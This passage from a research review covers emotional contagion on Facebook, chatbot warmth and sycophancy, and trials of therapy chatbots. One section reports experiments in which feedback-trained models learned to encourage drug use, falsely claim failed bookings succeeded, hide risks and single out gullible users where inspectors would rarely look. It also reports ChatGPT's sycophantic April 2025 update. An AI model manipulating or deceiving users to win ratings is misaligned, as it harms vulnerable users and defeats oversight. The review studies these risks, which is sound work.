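These changes are very small. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so withholding positive posts meant roughly one fewer positive word written for every five people. Kramer and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.02 for the two largest changes. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the percentages followed a bell curve, a random person shown fewer positive posts would use a smaller share of positive words than a random person in the control group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

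People wrote less cheerfully when they saw less of their friends' good news. The direction of this effect is still interesting because some researchers had expected friends' good news to make people feel worse by comparison, much as Mara does about her sister's career.

### Feeling, imitation and what seems fitting

John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, objected that the researchers hadn't measured anybody's mood, in comments that Catholic Counselors reprinted. The researchers didn't ask users how they felt. If a user's friends stopped posting cheerful news, she might write less cheerfully because she felt worse. But she might also be picking up her friends' wording, or feel that a joke would look out of place among gloomy posts.

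Kramer and colleagues accept that imitation may explain part of the result. They argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because people also used more positive words when negative posts disappeared, and more negative words when positive posts did. That is a reasonable argument, but it rests on the weakest numbers in the paper, and two of those look like misprints. For the rise in positive words, the paper gives a probability of less than 0.003 that chance alone would produce such a difference. The test statistic beside it, t = 2.19, implies a probability of about 0.03. For the rise in negative words it gives d = 0.001, but the reported t of 2.71 implies

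d ≈ 2 × 2.71 / √310,000 ≈ 0.01

Both effects could also occur without any change in mood if users adjusted their posts to what seemed appropriate. A feed with fewer complaints may seem like a better place to share good news.

Critics also faulted the software. According to Newser's *Inside Facebook's Secret Mood Experiment*, Grohol asked how it would handle "I am not happy", which contains a positive word. Language Jones' *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design*, a post on a linguistics blog, points out that jazz musicians use "bad" as praise, and that words like "sick" and "wicked" cause the same problem. Irony would also mislead the program. These errors affected the experiment twice, because the same program chose which posts to withhold and scored what people wrote. They probably don't explain the result, though, because the program misread everyone's posts in much the same way,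 which would normally make a difference between groups harder to detect rather than create one.

Other research supports the idea that emotional expression spreads, but leaves the link between expression and feeling uncertain. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) studied the effects of rain instead of altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' status updates, and of their friends' updates in cities where it was not raining.

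*Feeds Don't Tell the Whole Story* (2026) compared the emotions in tweets by 105 Persian speakers with friends' reports of how the tweeters felt offline. On average, the two mixes of emotions were 76 per cent similar, but the tweets were mostly neutral, while the friends mostly reported happiness. The mixes can also match even if someone posts their cheerful tweets on their worst days.

If a company measured users' wellbeing by the words in their posts, hiding their friends' bad news would raise the score slightly, whether users felt better or only wrote more cheerfully. Users would also know less about their friends' troubles and have fewer chances to help.

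### Whether small effects matter at scale

The Conversation's *Facebook emotions can be ‘viral’ but aren’t very contagious* called the emotional effects tiny. Kramer and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that they changed the feed only slightly and that emotional expression is hard to shift because so much in daily life affects mood. They also argue that small effects add up. By their estimate, even an effect of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates every day in early 2013. They think the findings could matter for public health because emotions are linked to physical health.

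The total is large mainly because Facebook has so many users. It doesn't show that anyone had a noticeably worse week. The argument about health works only if people's feelings changed along with their words.

Scale matters more clearly for a system that learns from its results, because a change too small for any user to notice can still be detectable across a large population. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.02, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a company would need about

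2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 39,000

people in each of two groups. A platform with 100 million users could run more than a thousand such comparisons at once and keep every change that raised the score.

### Consent and its effect on later research

The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided the project fell outside its programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an enormous outcry over the lack of consent beyond this agreement and the lack of meaningful outside ethical review.

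The journal responded within weeks. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human participants. But he was concerned that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Consent affects what an experiment can measure. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical concerns and observed Twitter users without manipulating what they saw. Observation makes it harder to tell whether friends influence one another or have similar lives. Researchers who recruit volunteers can assign them to groups at random and ask them how they feel, but volunteers know they are in a study and may differ from other users.

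### Experiments that asked people how they felt

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. They offered a random 27 per cent of each sample $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate them for only the first week. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

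Staying off Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. It is about 22 per cent as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. The Instagram result is less certain because it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Seven earlier, much smaller trials of giving up social media found a weighted average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations.

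However, leaving a platform changes more than what people see in their feeds. Participants who left Facebook moved most of the time they had spent there to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all of it. The results therefore compare each platform with whatever people used instead. Participants also knew that they had left, which could have affected their answers. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited completed the experiment.

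Reranking trials are closer to the 2014 design, because people keep using the platform while researchers change what it shows them. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X who agreed to install a browser extension. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week seeing far fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other political party or support for undemocratic practices. Others saw more of these posts, and each group had its own controls. Participants answered questions in their feeds about how strongly they felt certain emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

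Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4 when they saw more. Neither change significantly affected how calm or excited people felt. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is much better evidence about feelings than a word count, but the feelings may not have lasted. The questions appeared right after the spot where the extension had added or removed a hostile post. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in a survey at the end, which asked about the past week on a cruder five-point scale.

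*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. For up to six months, a browser extension applied one of five new rankings to their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, or left them unchanged. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce hostility between parties, and the fifth added news. The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

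The average effect on wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03, so an improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook is unlikely. Answers to an occasional question in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted showed no significant effect either, though few people responded. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

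### Influence without a reward for mood

These experiments are evidence that software can influence people's moods, or how they express them, at least slightly and briefly. They are much weaker evidence that training would lead a system to use that influence, because none of them rewarded a system for improving anyone's mood.

Kramer and colleagues describe the 2012 experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Users wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words when Facebook showed them fewer positive posts, and 0.3 per cent fewer when it showed them fewer negative ones. A company that wanted people to write more would have a reason to keep both kinds in the feed, even if the negative posts made users slightly gloomier.

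The small effects also do not set a limit on what a system trained to raise mood could achieve. Facebook used a list of words to choose which posts to withhold, and did not try to work out what would cheer up a particular person. A system rewarded for raising mood could learn that from each user's responses, and a chatbot could also write its own messages. Moods might still be hard to shift for long, as the six-month trial suggests. To test the incentive directly, researchers would have to reward a ranking algorithm for raising users' mood ratings and see whether it learned to hide bad news posted by their friends.

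## Mood after talking to AI compared with later wellbeing

In several recent trials, friendlier or more agreeable versions of a chatbot made people feel better straight after a conversation. The trials that also measured wellbeing weeks later found little or no benefit. Other experiments have examined whether a model trained on users' feedback learns to be friendlier or more agreeable by itself.

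### A dial for friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations, which are the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. If h stands for the activations at one layer of the model and v for the vector, the steered model carries on from

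h + λv

The researchers learned v from thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. Adding v makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. With λ at 1, Llama-3.1-70B's replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims of personal experience. With λ at −1, its replies were cold and formal. A written instruction can produce a similar contrast, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

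In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendlier settings with the two more distant ones. Points are out of 100, and SD stands for standard deviations.

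| Measure | When participants answered | Friendlier minus distant |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After each conversation | +7.40 points |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.22 points (not significant) |
| Mood | Before and after each emotional conversation | +2.53 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Weekly | +10.34 points |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | Weekly | +6.04 points |
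| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The friendlier versions' advantage in mood was small and shrank over time. Mood after talking to them fell by 0.12 points with each session, while mood after talking to the distant versions fell by 0.04, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. If both trends were straight lines, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points between the first session and the twentieth.

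There was a similar change in how engaging people found the chatbot. They rated the friendlier versions 11 points higher after the first conversation but only 4 points higher after the twentieth, partly because they came to find the distant versions more engaging. Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, so they would see something like the 11-point lead and overestimate how much users will value friendliness later.

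Participants' attachment to the chatbot grew as its appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between wanting and liking, which also complicates the story of the rats and their levers. About 23 per cent of participants came to like the chatbot less but became sadder to leave it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendlier version instead of a distant one, one more person will follow this pattern.

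Some of the sadness may have been an ordinary reaction to losing the chatbot, since most of the rise came in the last week, when participants' access was about to end. At the end, participants could also spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent did so, but on average the friendlier versions did not make people significantly more likely to say goodbye.

People liked the chatbot most and were most attached to it when λ, which set its friendliness, was 0.5. The warmest version put people off. By the researchers' scoring, the typical model released in 2025 was as friendly as their chatbot with λ at 0.28.

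### Emotional and social health after a month

The emotional health score combined answers about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score covered loneliness and contact with other people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so an improvement as large as the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook is unlikely.

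The trial compares how people felt just after a conversation with how they later described their health and relationships. Both measures are self-reported, and the trial did not measure whether participants slept better or saw more of their friends. Participants answered the final questions on the day of their last conversation, so the results don't show how they felt after they stopped using the chatbot.

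Both groups in the main comparison talked to an AI every weekday, so a difference of zero between them does not mean daily use had no effect. For a rough baseline, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people, who had one session and answered the same questions a month later. People who discussed emotional topics all month ended it with about the same emotional health as those who had discussed them once. People who debated policy all month ended it 0.09 standard deviations better off than those who had debated it once.

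Both groups came from the same pool, but participants were not randomly assigned to them, and people willing to commit to four weeks may differ from those who sign up for one session. The policy estimate is 0.09 with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is oddly lopsided, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

In the four-week trial, where assignment was random, people who discussed emotional topics finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be a missed benefit rather than direct harm, but this interpretation depends on the weaker comparison with the one-session group.

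The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the improvement in mood may therefore have come from the model agreeing with participants.

### Talking about a problem or about a hobby

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults hold one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group.

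Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure built from ten wellbeing questionnaires. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the hobby group's initial improvement had faded. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot knew personal details about them scored slightly higher, by 0.05, than people whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

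People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of the hobby group. People who act on advice may also have already been ready to make changes. The trial had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

These results could explain why the assistant turned Mara's conversations from work to cooking. If developers reward it for her wellbeing at the end of each chat, talking about cooking will tend to score higher than talking about her job search, because problems are unpleasant to discuss. A score taken three weeks later would favor neither topic, at least after one conversation.

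### Agreement and the people outside the conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied judgement instead of mood. They first gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum's users had decided against the writer. The models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

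They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic chatbot left people 1.03 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

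If Mara quarrelled with her sister, an assistant like this could leave her more sure of herself and less likely to call her sister. But Cheng and colleagues recorded what people intended to do about the conflict, and did not measure their wellbeing or what they later did.

The researchers also compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

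In their longest study, which lasted three weeks, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic group consistently felt better after their conversations than the other two chatbot groups. By the end, however, they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

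Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not manipulate that standard directly. If they are right, the chatbot raised people's standards, the opposite of what Mara's assistant did. Participants became less content with their social lives, even though those lives stayed much the same.

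Rating users' mood after each chat would therefore favour the sycophantic version, while asking them later about their social lives would favour the neutral one. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### Personalised models and signs of lasting benefit

An assistant that remembers its users might do them more good, or have more influence over them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in September, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information.

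People felt closer to the chatbot with each session (d = 0.19), and personalisation had no detectable effect on this. Participants with the memory version or the unpersonalised one also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those with the questionnaire version did not. Akbulut and colleagues did not report effects on wellbeing. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from spending a week thinking about relationships.

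Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) took posts from people struggling with self-discipline and compared the most popular human replies on Reddit with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters who give advice at work, such as teachers and counsellors, preferred the AI replies without knowing which they were, and the margin was wider when they ranked replies by likely long-term benefit. However, the raters were only predicting that benefit, and Luettgau and colleagues found that many people can follow an AI's advice without any measurable gain in wellbeing.

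Denton and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions improved long-term wellbeing and reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had a moderate social network. Mara sees nobody, so she may not benefit. Results for general-purpose assistants may not apply to chatbots designed to treat mental illness, which have their own trials.

### What models learn from users' feedback

In all these trials, the researchers decided how the chatbot would behave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would discover harmful ways of pleasing users during training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Language models simulated the users it talked to and rated its replies as good or bad. The researchers then trained the model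 on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

Within a few rounds the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried:

- When users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to take drugs or turn violent, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
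- When users raised political topics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The third setting is the closest to human-side wireheading. A simulated user who went ahead with the harmful act enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did and felt, not just by being agreeable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

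They also acknowledge that most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so they ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population in which as few as 2 per cent of users would. The background information hinted at which users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

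Targeting gullible users can earn an AI more points than treating all users alike. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gullible, and encouragement gains a point from each of them but loses a point from anyone else. Encouraging everybody would earn an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user. Encouraging only the gullible users would earn 0.02, slightly better than encouraging nobody. Targeting is also hard to catch. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involved a gullible user.

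The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation. When they let the model write out its reasoning, it often justified the rewarded behaviour instead of describing a plan to manipulate anyone.

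As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, the researchers gave their simulated users the weakness that the model then found during training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a later paper on misalignment in models that compete for audiences, cites research in which language models imitated aspects of human thinking and group behaviour. This research makes simulated users more credible in general, but it doesn't show how many real users resemble the gullible ones.

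*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned through repeated training on harmless material. One of its experiments keeps updating a model on feedback from simulated users who accept refusals and give only mild praise or ask for clear, useful explanations. If models become misaligned under such feedback, removing manipulable users from the training data would not be enough to prevent misalignment.

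### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a later, more specific account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Futurism adds that OpenAI had ignored expert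 testers' reports about the model's behaviour.

The episode supports the results from simulated users, because ratings from real people appear to have pushed a widely used model towards telling users what they wanted to hear. But it was not an experiment, and OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data were, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

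### From approval to a wellbeing score

None of these experiments rewarded a model based on mood ratings or life-satisfaction scores. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, and OpenAI's update partly did the same. Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's friendliness by hand.

People's approval of a reply doesn't always match its effect on their wellbeing. For example, they may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with their anger and leaves them angrier. Rewarding good mood would discourage such replies, so it might have prevented some of what went wrong in April 2025. It would do much less to discourage flattery, which people both approve of and enjoy.

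Training on mood after each conversation would probably favour friendliness too. If mood ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a company would need only about 1,000 users for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 2.53-point advantage that Kirk and colleagues found. A company with a large chatbot service could collect that many ratings long before it learned that the advantage shrinks.

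A score collected after a month looks safer on this evidence, because the friendlier versions did not raise it. However, Kirk and colleagues tested only one way of changing a chatbot's behaviour, and chose it in advance. A model trained on the one-month score could try many others, including lowering what people expect from their lives, which no chatbot in these trials was designed to do. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week study seems to have accidentally raised people's expectations, which made them less satisfied. Training on a satisfaction score would reward a model for lowering those expectations.

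## Trials of mental-health chatbots, symptom reports and everyday functioning

In trials, some chatbots designed to treat depression and anxiety have done better than the general-purpose assistant whose friendliness made no difference to users' emotional health after a month. People who used them for several weeks reported fewer symptoms than people who didn't. This is some of the best evidence that talking to an AI can improve wellbeing for longer than the conversation lasts. But researchers have mostly relied on symptom questionnaires, and have rarely checked whether people also slept longer, saw more of their friends or went back to work.

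### Symptoms, functioning and who reports them

The trials usually measure depression with the PHQ-9 and anxiety with the GAD-7. On both questionnaires, people rate how often each listed problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The maximum score is 27 on the nine-item PHQ-9 and 21 on the seven-item GAD-7. The PHQ-9 includes "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" and "trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much". The GAD-7 includes "not being able to stop or control worrying" and "trouble relaxing".

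A functional outcome measures what a person can do or does in daily life. On the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, people rate from 0 to 8 how much a problem interferes with work, running their home, social life, hobbies and close relationships. *Transdiagnostic Cognitive Control Training for Patients Waiting for Outpatient Psychotherapy*, a trial that used the scale, describes it as a self-report measure. A person who feels more hopeful may therefore report coping better at home even if they do no more housework than before.

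Whether a measure concerns symptoms or functioning is thus a separate matter from who supplies the answer:

| | The person reports it | Someone or something else records it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | PHQ-9, GAD-7 | A clinician's rating after an interview |
| Functioning | Work and Social Adjustment Scale, days the person remembers leaving home | An employer's record of days off sick, sleep recorded by a wristband, a clinic's record of appointments |

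The columns overlap a little because a clinician's rating depends partly on what the patient says. The rows also overlap, since poor sleep is both a symptom of depression and a problem in daily life.

### What improved in the trials

Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, followed a script that asked users about their mood and taught ideas from cognitive behavioural therapy through short videos and word games. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned students to use Woebot or read an e-book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group had lower depression scores than the e-book group (d = 0.44), but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or in positive or negative mood. Nine per cent of the Woebot group dropped out, compared with 31 per cent of the e-book group.

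Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, uses generative AI to write its own replies. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report a trial of Therabot in adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot and half went on a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list.

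The largest of these randomised trials tested Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps and combines several kinds of therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared it with weekly group therapy and a waiting list among distressed Israeli students. After 12 weeks, Kai users scored about 2 points better than the waiting list on both anxiety and depression. They also reported less anxiety than students in group therapy, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups. The lead author is chief psychologist at Kai's developer, according to ConsultantLive, a medical news site.

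| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Difference in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 70 students | E-book | 2 weeks | 2.5 points lower |
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 more without prompts | Fell 3.5 points more among people with depression |
| Kai | 995 students | Waiting list, group therapy | 12 weeks | 2.0 points lower than the waiting list |
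| Wysa | 76 patients waiting for therapy | Waiting without Wysa | 12 weeks | No clear difference |

The Wysa result comes from *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, a trial in London's public health service. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points on average with the chatbot and 2.59 without it. The trial lost 30 of its 76 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with questionnaires alone. They also found no significant differences in depression or anxiety, but they lost many of their 185 participants.

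Together, the trials suggest a modest average benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot, but anxiety was 0.03 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 trials of chatbots that write their own replies. Symptoms fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 (a substantial worsening) to 1.67 (a very large improvement).

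It is also unclear how long the benefits last. A 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found small improvements that peaked at about eight weeks, and no substantial effect at a three-month follow-up. Kai's advantage over the waiting list did last three months after the programme, but more than a third of participants had stopped answering by then.

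### The few trials that asked about daily life

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), quotes the trial's senior author describing "real-world improvements" that patients would probably notice in their daily lives. He may be right, but the trial didn't test this directly. Its registration, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (2023), lists three symptom questionnaires as the primary outcomes. The secondary outcomes were how people used the chatbot, Therabot, and what they thought of it.

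The next table compares what the main studies measured. It includes Ash, another therapy chatbot, because the researchers who studied it chose to ask about more than symptoms.

| Chatbot | Self-reported symptoms | Self-reported functioning | Other self-reports | Recorded by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Depression, anxiety | None | Mood | App use |
| Therabot | Depression, anxiety, eating disorders | None | Bond with the chatbot, satisfaction with it | App use, safety incidents |
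| Kai | Depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress | None | Wellbeing, life satisfaction | App use |
| Wysa | Depression, anxiety | Partly, through quality of life | Views of the app | App use |
| Ash | Inflated self-image | Sleep quality, days leaving home | Satisfaction with life and relationships, bond with the chatbot | App use |

None of the five studies reports a measure of everyday functioning recorded by anyone other than the participant. The wider literature looks similar. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, a review of nine studies of students, found that the most common measures were the GAD-7 (for anxiety), the PHQ-9 (for depression) and a mood questionnaire. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists at least 28 scales from the trials it covers.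 Only a few mainly cover daily life, such as one on how active depressed people are, and these are also questionnaires.

In the Ash study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by following 1,284 new users for four weeks. They measured each outcome with a single question. For one, users rated how satisfied they were with their lives from 0 to 10, which is almost the same question Mara's app uses. The average rose from 4.96 to 5.46, or 0.20 standard deviations. Self-rated sleep quality rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

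People reported leaving home on an average of 5.10 days in the past week, up from 4.83, or about one more day out per month. This improvement of 0.14 standard deviations was the smallest in the study. The question also left the least room for interpretation, which may be why the answers changed less. But someone who already goes out most days can't improve much on this measure, and a month may be too short for habits to change.

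The researchers also asked users whether they had special abilities that others lack, to check whether flattery from the chatbot was inflating their views of themselves. The answers didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group and included only people who answered both surveys. Three of its four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Researchers have occasionally asked participants about the care they used. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a trial in which some people waiting for eating-disorder treatment had one session with a chatbot. A month later, 15 of the 30 people in the chatbot group said they had started treatment, as did 14 of the 30 in the control group. This similarity may show only that clinics, rather than patients, decide when treatment begins.

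There is too little evidence to say how closely functioning follows symptoms when people use chatbots. In the Wysa trial, neither depression nor quality of life differed clearly between the groups. The Therabot and Kai trials found clear reductions in symptoms but did not measure daily functioning separately.

### Why scores can change when daily life stays the same

Waiting lists are a poor substitute for a placebo. People on one know they are missing out, and may feel disappointed or put off looking for other help. In the Kai trial, more than half of the chatbot's advantage in anxiety came from the waiting list getting worse. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), which appears to analyse most of the same students, gives the averages. Anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 in the Kai group and rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting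 list, so the gap between the two changes was

(7.22 − 6.31) + (8.66 − 7.50) = 0.91 + 1.16 = 2.07

This doesn't make the comparison invalid. If exams or the security situation in Israel made all the students more anxious, Kai may have protected its users from some of the increase. But anxiety rose just as much in group therapy, which is odd for a treatment. Students who had hoped for the app and got a weekly meeting of 20 people may also have been disappointed.

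People also tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, and many then improve without it. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved 43 per cent as much as those who used Therabot. The Ash study had no waiting-list group, so nobody knows how much of its users' improvement would have happened anyway.

Participants in these trials also knew whether they had a chatbot. Someone who expects an app to help may look for signs that it has, or want to give the researchers good news. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) consider expectations and novelty as possible explanations for the gains in their chatbot study.

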